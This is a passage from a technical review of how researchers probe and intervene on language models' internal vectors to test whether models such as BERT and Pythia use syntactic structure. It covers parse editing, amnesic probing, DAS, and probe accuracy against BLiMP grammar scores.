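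Results for some phrase types are also more encouraging than the totals. On the standard test set, Wu and colleagues recovered more noun phrases than right-branching trees did (44.6% against 25.0%) and more prepositional phrases (50.6% against 42.4%), but fewer verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%). BERT's matrix therefore contains information about noun phrases, even though the dependency trees often attach determiners and adjectives to the wrong word.

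Niu and colleagues recommend returning to trained probes and testing how accurate they are without BERT's vectors. They trained a network to write out phrase trees from several sources of information, such as part-of-speech tags, phrase heights and BERT's vectors, then removed one source at a time. If accuracy drops without BERT's vectors, the vectors must have supplied something that the other sources and the probe's training could not. They conclude that BERT contains important syntactic information, but not enough to reproduce phrase structure in full.

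### Is human grammar the wrong analogy?

Buder-Gröndahl's conclusion depends on the claims that the trees differ from every plausible human grammar and that they show how BERT organises sentences. The evidence for the first claim is good, because changing the annotation scheme would remove some of the differences involving prepositions and possessives, but not determiners attached to main verbs or subjects attached to the wrong clause.

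The second claim is much less secure, because nobody has shown that perturbed masking would recover a grammar that a model did have. One could check by training a small BERT on an artificial language with known dependency rules, confirming that it had learned them, and then building trees from its impact matrix. If those trees were wrong too, the errors in English would be weak evidence about BERT.

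A single matrix may also be too coarse. Graichen and colleagues note that earlier reviews found some syntactic relations in groups of neurons and in specialised attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between words. Perturbed masking measures the combined effect of all these parts. If one part linked determiners to nouns while several others passed along the meaning of the main verb, the verb could easily have the larger total impact.

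The advice to explain language models in their own terms doesn't depend on these trees. *The Universe of Utterances According to BERT* (2023) also started from patterns in BERT's activations instead of linguistic categories, although it studied vectors for whole sentences. Even in the higher layers, it found mostly a mixture of low-level features, many related to sentence complexity. This suggests that familiar categories may not be the most prominent ones in BERT, but it doesn't show that BERT lacks them.

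Buder-Gröndahl acknowledges that the study covers one model (BERT-base), one method and one English dataset, and that finding examples by hand limits how many cases it can examine. The method doesn't transfer directly to GPT-type models, because they can't use the words after a hidden word to guess it.

Perturbed masking has an advantage over a trained probe because it measures an effect inside BERT. If hiding "know" changes the vector at the position of "why", BERT's processing of that position must depend on "know". But hiding a word removes its meaning, word class and grammatical form all at once, so the size of the change can't show whether the dependence is syntactic.

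## Changing the encoded syntax and watching the model's behaviour

Perturbed masking hides a word and so removes all information about it, whereas an intervention on the model's vectors can target a single property. The effect on the model's predictions depends on the property. BERT becomes more likely to choose "were" over "was" when researchers edit its vectors to encode a plural reading of the sentence. But it predicts words almost as well after they erase phrase boundaries from its last layer, even though a probe could identify those boundaries about 85% of the time.

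### Why a probe cannot show use

Two language models could have identical first six layers but differ in how their later layers choose between "is" and "are". In one model, the later layers might use the grammatical number of the subject, which layer 6 encodes, while in the other they use only the number of the nearest noun. A probe trained on layer 6 to predict the subject's number would be equally accurate on both models, because it would get the same vectors and labels from each, even though only one model uses the subject's number to choose the verb.

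A better probe can't fix this, because probes are trained and tested without using the layers that differ. The models' outputs do differ, for example after "the keys to the cabinet", but we can't tell from the outputs which piece of encoded information caused the difference. Comparing probe accuracy with grammatical performance across many models has a similar weakness, since a model could do well on both for unrelated reasons.

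An intervention changes the subject's number in the layer-6 vectors without changing the sentence. If the first model then switches from "is" to "are", its later layers must depend on something the researcher changed.

As Harding warns, an edit can damage other information, so the output changes for an unrelated reason. It can also miss the copy of the information that the later layers use, so the output stays the same even though the model uses the property.

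### Editing a different parse into BERT

In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) built test sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". With "were" in the blank, the woman saw them both falling, but with "was", the sentence makes two separate statements and only the dog was falling. "Dog" and "boy" are one step apart in the first parse tree and three steps apart in the second.

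The method uses an ordinary syntactic probe in reverse:

1. Run BERT up to a chosen layer and save the vectors for the sentence.
2. Choose one of the two parses and compute the probe's loss with that parse as the correct answer.
3. Adjust the vectors in small steps that reduce the loss, while keeping the probe's weights fixed.
4. Stop when 5,000 steps in a row bring no improvement, put the new vectors back into BERT, and let the remaining layers predict the missing word.

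In symbols, each step replaces the vectors *z* with

*z* − η∇L(probe(*z*), parse)

where η sets the size of the step and ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to the vectors. The result approximates the vectors BERT might have computed if it had settled on that parse.

Tucker and colleagues tested a version of BERT-large on 243 sentences of this kind and on 60 like "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", where the missing word could be an adverb such as "immediately" or a pronoun such as "she". They used Hewitt and Manning's linear distance and depth probes, along with distance probes of two and three layers.

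Edits made with distance probes changed BERT's predictions in the expected direction. With the three-layer probe, the plural parse made plural verbs more likely than the singular parse did in layers 4 to 21. In the sentences about the vet, the parse that calls for an adverb made adverbs more likely than the other parse did in layers 5 to 19.

General damage to the vectors can't easily explain this, because both parses require edits and there is no reason for damage alone to favour "were" after one edit and "was" after the other. The vet sentences provide a further check, because the missing word depends on "ran" in both parses and the main difference is whether "vet" belongs to "scratched" or to "ran". The edit therefore changed BERT's prediction for a word whose own head stayed the same.

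Depth probes had no consistent effect, although they were accurate. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT relies on something like tree distance.

The linear distance probe also worked, but less well than the multilayer ones, and they take this as a reason to doubt the usual preference for simple probes. An intervention does weaken one argument for that preference. If the structure came only from fitting a powerful probe, edits based on it should have no systematic effect on BERT's predictions. But the result shows only that multilayer probes are better guides for editing vectors. Without an intervention, their accuracy is as hard to interpret as before.

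Tucker and colleagues found that changing the encoded syntax had no consistent effect on a BERT model fine-tuned to answer questions. For example, they gave it "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. The answer depends on whether "who were desperate" describes both groups or only the men. The edits changed the probe's parse as intended, but the model's answer depended more on which layer they edited than on which parse they chose. They suggested that this model might not use the syntax its vectors encode, but acknowledged that they couldn't prove it.

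### When the model stores syntax twice

The negative result depended on the probe. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) point out in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* that a model may store the same syntactic information more than once. Suppose a vector contains two identical copies of a word's depth in the tree. A probe can learn to use only the second copy, while the model's later layers use only the first. An edit based on that probe changes the second copy, which alters the probe's output without affecting the model's.

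Their solution was to train the probe with dropout, which randomly hides numbers during training. Hewitt and Liang had tested dropout as a way to limit memorisation, but here its purpose is to make the probe use both copies. A probe that gives the two copies weights of 0 and 1 can predict the depth perfectly without dropout, but it fails whenever dropout hides the second copy. A probe that spreads its weight over both does better. An edit based on the new probe then changes both copies, including the one the model reads.

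Tucker and colleagues checked for duplication by splitting the vectors of BERT-base into two halves of 384 numbers each. They estimated that the halves carried 2.2 and 2.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) of information about word depth, and that the whole vector carried 2.7. The whole would carry 4.8 if the halves held separate information.

The overlap doesn't show that BERT keeps two copies of the syntactic information in a form its later layers could use. Pimentel and colleagues argue that any set of numbers that distinguishes every word in every context contains, in principle, all the information about syntax. Each half of a BERT vector probably distinguishes words this well.

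The interventions are more convincing. With 40% dropout, edits based on depth probes clearly shifted BERT's choice between singular and plural verbs, while those based on depth probes without dropout again had little or no effect. The question-answering model now responded too, most clearly for questions such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" and less for relative clauses and phrases like "with the telescope".

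Besides adding dropout, Tucker and colleagues trained their probes for up to 100 passes through the data, where the earlier study had stopped at 30. Even without dropout, their distance probe had a small effect on the question-answering model, and this effect shrank when they went back to 30 passes. Dropout made the probes slightly less accurate at parsing, so better parsing doesn't explain its benefit.

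Tucker and colleagues also used the method to correct the model's mistakes. In "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green", the verb "was" shows that the cabinet is green. When they edited the correct parse into layer 4 for 288 questions of this type, the model's answers improved. This is some of the best evidence in either study, because random damage to a model's vectors should rarely improve its answers.

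The edits had no effect on two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ambiguous sentences, both models always answered yes, and no edit shifted more than 1% of the probability. Tucker and colleagues infer that these models may not use syntax. In another test, editing in the correct parse also left accuracy unchanged, but one of the models was already 99% accurate on those sentences, so it had almost no room to improve.

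### Erasing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties from BERT's vectors instead of changing them. If BERT uses parts of speech to predict words, for example, it should predict worse without them. The method, called iterative nullspace projection, works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe uses.
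3. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its directions too, and continue until a new probe does no more than one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label.

For a single direction *w* of length 1, the removal is

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*

If *h* is (2, 1) and *w* is (0.6, 0.8), then *h*·*w* is 2, and subtracting 2*w* from *h* gives *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). Every vector changed this way scores zero on the old probe, so the probe can no longer tell them apart.

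Removing directions from a vector can damage it, whatever those directions encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. The table shows how often BERT-base correctly predicted a hidden word after each kind of removal from its final vectors. With nothing removed, it was right 57.0% of the time on the text used for the first three rows and 57.7% on the text used for the other rows.

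| Property | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of dependency relations | 71.2% | 820 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Detailed tags | 78.3% | 675 | 24.7% | 6.0% |
| Coarse tags | 84.4% | 240 | 54.6% | 33.3% |
| Types of named entity | 90.7% | 95 | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.5% | 35 | 57.5% | 56.9% |
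| End of a phrase | 83.2% | 52 | 57.3% | 56.2% |

The result for coarse tags, such as noun and verb, is the most persuasive. Removing 240 random directions lowered BERT's performance by about two percentage points, while erasing the tags lowered it by about 24.

The errors were also the kind one would expect. Accuracy fell from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners and from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions, but on nouns it fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. BERT often replaced a grammatical word with a noun, verb or adjective, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". These results come close to meeting Harding's criterion for use.

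The first row is not evidence about dependency relations. BERT-base's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 820 directions leaves no information, and the random removal gives exactly the same score. Elazar and colleagues base their claim that these relations matter on a version of the experiment in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Removing 738 directions there lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 7.1%. But removing random directions lowered it to 12.3%, so most of the loss came from how many directions they removed.

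To check whether the erasure had also removed other information, they gave the correct labels back to BERT and retrained its final step. For coarse tags, accuracy on hidden words rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%. They take a full recovery as a sign that the erasure was selective. But the true tag of a hidden word is also a strong hint about the word itself, which may have made up for the loss of other information.

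Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but that the model hardly uses at the point where the researchers removed it. Erasing them lowered accuracy by around one percentage point, but raised it slightly in the version with visible words.

BERT may still use phrase boundaries, because the erasure took place after the last layer and earlier layers could already have used them. When Elazar and colleagues erased the boundaries from earlier layers, the effect on BERT's predictions of hidden words was largest in the middle of the network, at layer 6 for the ends of phrases and at layers 5 and 7 for the starts. The effect for the starts was small even at those layers.

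The study's main finding is that a probe's accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with the property's importance to the model. But this figure is based on only six properties, and the number of directions removed varied widely among them. Two rows of the table are better evidence. Probes identified coarse tags and the starts of phrases about equally well, but erasing the tags hurt the model's performance far more.

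### Deleting one direction is not enough

Erasure takes many rounds of training, so researchers often delete only the direction that a single probe uses. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe on the vectors after this kind of deletion and found that the information was usually still there. In one small transformer, the original and new probes were both 100% accurate. In a small Mamba model (a newer type of network that, like an LSTM, carries forward a running summary), accuracy was 98.7% before the deletion and 98.8% with a new probe afterwards. In 58 of 60 trained models, the new probe's accuracy was within two percentage points of the original's.

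Deleting the direction a probe uses can leave the property recoverable from the remaining vector. Suppose a property *y* is either 0 or 1, and the model stores it twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). The probe reads the first number. Deleting its direction gives (0, *y*), which the old probe can't use, but a new probe can read *y* from the second number.

The effect on the model depends on which number its later layers read. If they read the first, the model fails even though *y* is still available. If they read the second, nothing changes even though the model relies on *y* completely. Dropout helped Tucker and colleagues avoid this second outcome.

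Jiang found both outcomes, using formal tasks instead of natural-language syntax. One task was to track how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested, which resembles the nesting of clauses. Another, called parity, was to say whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even. Deleting the probe's direction reduced models' accuracy by nearly a third on bracket depth, but by between 0% and 4.9% on parity.

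Jiang is right that neither result shows whether the model needs the information. A large drop can still show that the model uses the probe's direction, though a drop near zero is much harder to interpret. Deleting random directions with similar variance had almost no effect, so the damage was specific to the direction the probe had found.

Jiang then used iterative nullspace projection, as Elazar and colleagues had done. Their version trains a new probe after each deletion, so it already includes the refit test. The table gives the loss as a share of the accuracy above chance, so a loss of 1 means the model's accuracy fell to chance.

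| Task and model | Directions removed | Loss, probe directions | Loss, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, small transformer | about 96 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Parity, small Mamba | about 72 | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | up to 256 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | up to 256 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 32 | 0.83 | 0.04 |
| Bracket depth, small transformer | 100 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

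Jiang trained two language models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, further on these tasks. Removing many directions from Pythia-160M eliminated 71% of its above-chance accuracy on parity. Deleting a single direction had lowered its accuracy by at most 3.6 percentage points, which alone would have suggested that the model hardly used what the probe found.

Even then, the erasure was usually incomplete. Across both tasks, only 4 of 16 runs with these two language models reached the point where a new probe did no better than chance. The losses also varied widely from run to run. The figures of 0.71 and 0.89 therefore show that the models relied heavily on the removed directions, but they don't measure how large the loss would be after a complete erasure.

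The last two rows show why the number of directions removed matters. When 32 were removed, the probe's directions were clearly more important than random ones. When 100 of the 128 were removed, removing random directions was destructive too. The results for dependency relations in *Amnesic Probing* have the same problem.

One of the four small Mamba models trained on parity was an exception. After 23 directions were removed, a new linear probe performed at chance, but the model still solved the task. Either the model stored the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read, or it didn't need the answer at that layer.

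Deletion did the most damage in a different layer from the one with the most accurate probe. For bracket depth in Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked in the last layer, but deleting the probe's direction was most harmful four layers earlier, where performance fell by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, deletion was also most harmful four layers before the one with the most accurate probe. Elazar and colleagues found something similar for coarse tags in BERT. Erasing the tags did the most damage to predictions of masked words around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probe accuracy was high only towards the last layers. Choosing a layer by its probe accuracy, as many studies do, can therefore lead researchers to intervene in the wrong layer.

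### Searching for directions that change the output

Another approach is to choose a direction for its effect on the model instead of its value to a probe. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, compared the two on 29 grammatical tasks, using Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each task consists of pairs of sentence beginnings that differ in one grammatical feature:

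- "The author near the senators", which calls for "is"
- "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are"

The intervention runs the model on both beginnings and replaces one component of the first vector with the matching component of the second. If *b* and *s* are the two vectors and *a* is a direction of length 1, the new vector is

*b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*)*a*

Everything at right angles to *a* stays the same. If *a* captures whether the subject is singular or plural, the model should now predict "are" after the singular beginning.

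For a linear probe, *a* is the direction that best separates singular from plural vectors. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead starts with a random direction and adjusts it until the swap makes the model predict the second sentence's continuation. Unlike the probe, DAS therefore trains on the model's output.

Arora and colleagues measure the effect as a log odds-ratio. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 60% and "are" 5% before the swap, so "is" is 12 times as likely. After the swap, "is" has 10% and "are" has 30%, so "are" is three times as likely. The odds have changed by a factor of 36, and the score is the natural log of 36, or about 3.6. A score of 0 means no effect. For each layer, they take the largest average effect at any position in the sentence, then average these values over layers.

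To see how much of the effect came from the search itself, they adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. In the control version, Pythia has to predict, for example, "dog" after a singular subject and "give" after a plural one. This pairing is arbitrary, so the model should not already have learned it. Selectivity is again the real score minus the control score.

| Pythia model | Effect, DAS | Effect, probe | Selectivity, DAS | Selectivity, probe |
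|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 3.94 | 1.16 | 1.84 | 1.38 |
| 160 million | 7.93 | 3.13 | 2.93 | 3.27 |
| 1 billion | 10.74 | 3.66 | 3.34 | 4.24 |
| 6.9 billion | 9.95 | 3.42 | 2.48 | 3.79 |

In the largest model, the probe's direction changed the odds by a factor of about 31, while a random direction had almost no effect (0.01). This is good evidence that probes often find directions the model uses. DAS changed the odds by a factor of about 21,000, but most of that effect disappeared when Arora and colleagues subtracted the control score. The probe was more selective than DAS in every model in the table except the smallest.

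An example shows how DAS can succeed on a meaningless task. Suppose the first number in a vector is 0 for singular and 1 for plural, but no later layer uses it. Raising the second number makes "give" more likely, but that number is 0 in both sentences. The singular vector is therefore (0, 0) and the plural vector is (1, 0). If DAS finds the direction (0.6, 0.8), the swap turns the singular vector into (0.36, 0.48). Because the direction combines the two numbers, the swap raises the second one and makes "give" more likely, even though the model doesn't use the singular/plural distinction to predict "give".

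A probe for grammatical number would find the direction (1, 0), which changes only the unused first coordinate, so the swap would have no effect. A probe trains without the model's output, so it can't search for a switch of this kind, which explains why its selectivity held up.

Arora and colleagues also found that DAS produced effects in a newly initialised model, which had not learned any grammar. A high DAS score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model has a grammatical mechanism. But DAS and the probe largely agreed on where in the sentence and the network the effects were strongest. In "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed", for example, DAS traced the effect of "No" to "that", then to "has" and then to "landed", where the model uses it to predict "any". Agreement between such different methods makes it less likely that the whole route is an artefact of DAS.

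### Testing a direction on new languages and constructions

A stricter test of DAS is to find a direction with one set of sentences and apply it to a different set. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues, 2026) does this across 15 languages, although not every language suited every task. For instance, a direction that controls "is" and "are" in English might also control the corresponding verbs in Italian or Bulgarian. The study tested four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

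They studied verb agreement, the gender of pronouns, and questions such as "I know what she saw". In that sentence, "what" is the object of "saw", so the position after the verb is empty. Linguists call the link between "what" and the empty position a filler-gap dependency.

For all three, directions from one language worked in others, with significantly larger effects than in two controls. One control paired the sentences with unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". The other applied each direction to a different construction, for example using a verb-agreement direction on pronouns. This makes it unlikely that DAS had found an arbitrary switch, which would not be expected to work in another language.

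A direction could still transfer without encoding any grammar if the model stores translations such as "is" and "è" in similar ways. Boguraev and colleagues therefore tested the directions with grammatical continuations that had not appeared in training, and most of the effect remained. They could run this test for agreement and filler-gap dependencies but not for gender.

They also found that transfer was stronger between languages with similar syntax, and they consider this further evidence against the translation explanation. This argument is less convincing because, by their own measurements, such languages also tend to share more vocabulary and word pieces.

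*Filling in the Mechanisms* (Desai and Nair, 2026) tested transfer between English questions, such as "Who did the teacher like?", and topicalisation in a small model trained on about 100 million words. Topicalisation is a rare construction that moves the object to the front, as in "The author, the teacher liked".

Directions found on questions scored 10.56 when tested on questions and 6.21 when tested on topicalisation. Directions found on topicalisation scored 9.79 on topicalisation and 7.82 on questions. When the model had trained on only a million words, directions found and tested on questions scored about 0.8, so most of the later effect must come from something the model learned.

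Desai and Nair interpret their scores against those in *CausalGym*, where DAS also did well on arbitrary labels, so the transfer scores are more informative than the higher scores within each construction. Even so, the model may learn from both constructions that the sentence can end after the verb, and Desai and Nair acknowledge that punctuation could have influenced the results.

### Interventions measured by a probe

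Some interventions change a model's vectors without testing its output. For example, *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* gave "expect" the vector of "think". As a control, it also swapped verbs that introduce the same type of clause. The effects of those swaps had no consistent direction and were generally smaller. This is a good control because it separates the effect of changing the clause type from the effect of changing the verb.

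However, the outcome was a distance measured by a structural probe, so the experiment doesn't show that the model uses those distances to predict words. The study leaves that question open. One way to address it would be to check whether the same swap also changes the verb forms the model predicts.

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, do test behaviour. They approximate a network's vector for a sentence with a formula that combines each word with its role:

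E = W(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

Here *f*ᵢ is a vector for a word and *r*ᵢ is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The operation ⊗ multiplies every number in *f*ᵢ by every number in *r*ᵢ. *W* and *b* then convert the sum into the format of the network's vectors. Because each word is paired with its role, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" get different vectors, whereas a plain sum of word vectors would be the same for both.

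In one example, McCoy and colleagues start with "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" and change the role of "clever" so that it describes the object. The network then behaves as if the sentence were "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The edit changes only how the words fit together, so it tests structure more directly than an experiment on singular and plural nouns. The formula is also fitted to the network's vectors rather than its output, which avoids the main weakness of DAS. But the researchers still choose the roles, so success doesn't show that the network has exactly those categories.

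### When a probe's direction matters

A linear method that is designed to separate two classes may have little effect on the model's behaviour. In the largest Pythia model, the direction from a logistic-regression probe had an effect of 3.42, and the difference between the average vectors for the two classes, such as singular and plural, had an effect of 2.91. The direction from linear discriminant analysis, another standard way to separate two classes, had an effect of only 0.27.

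This is probably because discriminant analysis gives extra weight to directions in which the vectors barely vary. Such directions can help a classifier, but the components along them are almost the same in both sentences, so swapping them changes very little. Jiang found a similar problem on Mamba-130M, where the probe's direction carried no more variance than a random one. Deleting that direction seemed to have no effect on the model, but the model lost most of its accuracy when many directions were erased.

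Changing representations along probe directions has affected models' predictions most clearly for features that directly limit the next or missing word, such as its part of speech or whether a verb should be singular or plural. For whole parse trees, the evidence comes mainly from BERT and is strongest with multilayer probes, so it supports the linear structural probe less. Changing the encoded phrase boundaries had little effect at BERT's last layer, but it may have more effect at earlier layers.

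Several edits that seemed not to affect behaviour, including those to the question-answering model and the deletions on parity, did affect it once researchers changed more of the encoded information. An edit with no effect is therefore little evidence that the model doesn't use the syntax, unless a new probe can't recover that syntax from the edited vectors. Even then, the result applies only to that layer and to information that kind of probe can read.

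## Probe accuracy and grammatical performance across 32 models

Interventions can show whether a single model uses the syntax that a probe finds in its vectors. Researchers can also compare many models to see whether those whose syntax is easier to probe judge grammar better. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared 32 models this way and found that probe accuracy poorly predicted scores on a standard grammar test.

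### Judging grammar by probability

The test was BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). A minimal pair is two sentences that differ just enough to make one grammatical and the other not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BLiMP's 67 sets of 1,000 pairs fall into broader groups such as subject-verb agreement. The table shows pairs from five groups, with accuracy in percent.

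| Group | Grammatical | Ungrammatical | 5-gram model | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Filler-gap | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
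| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 sets | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, and its low scores suggest that short word sequences are not enough to solve the test. The last column gives the accuracy of individual people. The majority vote of 20 people matched the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

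BLiMP avoids the main problem with probes because it doesn't require training a classifier on grammatical labels. Its weakness is that scripts generated its sentences from templates. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises these sentences for implausible meanings and low structural diversity. Implausibility should matter little, since it affects both sentences in a pair. Low diversity matters more when comparing BLiMP with probes, because sentences in the same set have similar trees and their probe scores may therefore vary little.

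### The models and the syntactic probes

The 32 models have between 14 million and 8 billion parameters. Twenty-one are left-to-right models, such as GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, and seven are BERT-like models, such as RoBERTa. The other four are versions of T5, which processes its input in both directions and then generates its output from left to right. For the left-to-right models, Agarwal and colleagues added up the log probabilities of the words in each sentence. As a substitute for the other 11, they hid each word in turn and added up the log probabilities of the hidden words.

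They trained three linear probes on Penn Treebank text, with UD trees from an automatic parser:

- The structural probe learns distances in the tree, as in Hewitt and Manning's work.
- The orthogonal probe learns the same distances, but may only rotate or reflect the vectors and then stretch or shrink each dimension.
- The head-word probe picks a head for each word.

The first two are scored by UUAS and the third by UAS. Before training, Agarwal and colleagues subtracted each word's starting vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning. They chose a layer for each model based on probe accuracy on the treebank, then ran the probes on BLiMP's grammatical sentences.

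### A control for the general quality of the vectors

If one model was trained on far more text than another, its vectors will probably be better in many ways, which could make its trees easier to probe. It will probably also do better on BLiMP. Probe accuracy and BLiMP scores would then rise together even if neither model used the encoded trees to judge grammar.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a fourth probe to predict something that does not depend on sentence structure. The targets come from GloVe's fixed word vectors. The procedure is as follows:

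1. Find every pair of words in a sentence that have the same part-of-speech tag. In "The dog slept on a mat", the pairs are "The" and "a", and "dog" and "mat".
2. Compute the straight-line distance between the two words' GloVe vectors.
3. Train a linear map, B, so that the distance between the two words' mapped model vectors matches the GloVe distance.

In symbols, training minimises

Σ over sentences of (1/n) Σ Huber(‖B(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖, ‖*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ‖)

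where *h* is a model vector, *v* is a GloVe vector and n is the number of words in the sentence. The inner sum covers only pairs with the same tag. Huber loss squares small errors but grows more slowly for large ones, so a few extreme pairs can't dominate. The probe's score is the rank correlation between predicted and actual distances.

In GloVe, nouns tend to be closer to other nouns than to verbs. Without the same-tag rule, the probe could therefore improve its score by detecting word class, which is grammatical information.

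To check that the control probe ignores context, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-4o write ten sentences for each of 500 words, using the word in very different contexts. The model's vectors for a word varied across the ten sentences, but hardly varied after the control probe's map. A map that shrinks every vector would also reduce this variation, so a better check would compare the variation within each word to the variation between words.

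The control also measures only how well the vectors preserve word meaning. A model could be better in other ways that raise both its probe accuracy and its BLiMP score.

### The regressions

Each model supplies one data point. The regression fits a straight line,

y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + error

where y is BLiMP accuracy and x₁ is the probe's score. A second version adds β₂x₂, where x₂ is the control probe's score. If β₁ shrank towards zero in the second version, general vector quality would be a likely explanation for the original relationship.

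For the structural probe on all of BLiMP, β₁ is 0.133, so a UUAS ten points higher goes with BLiMP accuracy about 1.3 points higher. The p-value is 0.117, so if there were no relationship, a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 12% of the time. The adjusted R² is 0.049, so probe scores account for about 5% of the variation in BLiMP accuracy between models. Adding the control lowers the slope to 0.109.

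The orthogonal probe gives a similar result (p = 0.157), and the head-word probe's slope is zero to three decimal places. Only the control probe trained on the head-word probe's layers significantly predicted scores on the whole benchmark (p = 0.031, adjusted R² 0.117). That fit is weak too, but this control, which measures word meaning, predicted overall grammar scores better than any of the syntactic probes.

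The next table gives results for the structural probe and its control on separate groups of sets.

| Group | Slope, structural probe | p | Adjusted R² | p, control | Adjusted R², control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement | 0.165 | 0.019 | 0.268 | 1.0 | 0.005 |
| Binding | 0.398 | 0.106 | 0.178 | 1.0 | −0.009 |
| Ellipsis | −0.421 | 0.106 | 0.181 | 1.0 | −0.018 |
| Subject-verb agreement | −0.108 | 1.0 | 0.007 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
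| Filler-gap | −0.028 | 1.0 | −0.033 | 1.0 | −0.016 |
| Irregular forms | −0.046 | 1.0 | −0.029 | 0.009 | 0.299 |

(Adjusted R² can fall below zero when a predictor explains almost nothing.)

Structural probe accuracy has no significant relationship with performance on subject-verb agreement or filler-gap dependencies, although these are among the tasks where a parse tree should help most. Only performance on anaphor agreement is significantly related to probe accuracy, for both the structural and the orthogonal probe.

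Agarwal and colleagues advise caution about that exception because the control probe, which has nothing to do with syntax, reached significance on irregular forms. A syntactic probe could also match one task by chance. The warning is fair, but the control does not explain the exception itself. It has no relationship with anaphor agreement, and adding it leaves the structural probe's slope almost unchanged, at 0.168. The control's success on irregular forms may also not be pure chance, since choosing "broke" over "broken" depends partly on knowing particular words. Their other explanation is that nearly all the models score above 93% on anaphor agreement, so the fit rests on very small differences.

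The p-values in the table include a correction for testing 13 groups, because each test is another chance of a false positive. The correction is sensible, but without it, five of the 13 groups would have p-values below 0.05 for the structural probe, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. Two of the five slopes are negative, so models with more accurate probes did worse on those groups. The same 32 models supply every result, so five false positives together are more likely than they would be if the tests were independent. Even so, the data fit "no consistent relationship" better than "no relationship at all".

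### The critical edge

A high UUAS may not help a model with the particular contrast that BLiMP tests. Take this pair:

- The prints of every vase aggravate Nina.
- The prints of every vase aggravates Nina.

The verb must agree with "prints", not with the nearer noun "vase", so the link between "prints" and "aggravate" is the critical edge. The tree has six links, leaving out the root and punctuation. A probe could miss the critical edge and still score 83% by finding the other five.

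Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the structural probe found the critical edge in the same sentences where the model chose correctly. They used four difficult sets of sentences, two on agreement with a distracting noun and two on filler-gap dependencies. In three of the four sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40–60% of the time for most models.

Many agreement sentences had to be discarded because UD does not always link the subject to the word that agrees with it. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", the subject "plays" agrees with "have", but UD attaches it to "alarmed". Only 236 and 345 of the 1,000 pairs in the two agreement sets remained.

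The match rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often each side succeeds. Here is an invented example with 100 pairs:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe finds the edge | 40 | 0 |
| Probe misses the edge | 40 | 20 |

The outcomes match in 60 of 100 cases, compared with the 44 expected if they were unrelated. The model is right every time the probe finds the edge, and only two thirds of the time otherwise. Outcomes can therefore be strongly related even when the match rate is only 60%. A higher match rate is not necessarily evidence of a relationship, because if the probe and the model each succeeded 90% of the time, unrelated outcomes would match in 82% of cases.

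The critical-edge test also has a timing problem for the 21 left-to-right models. When such a model chooses between "aggravate" and "aggravates", it has processed only "The prints of every vase". The probe finds the edge using the vector for "aggravate", which the model computes after that choice. The choice depends on whether the earlier vectors record that a plural subject still lacks its verb, which the test does not measure.

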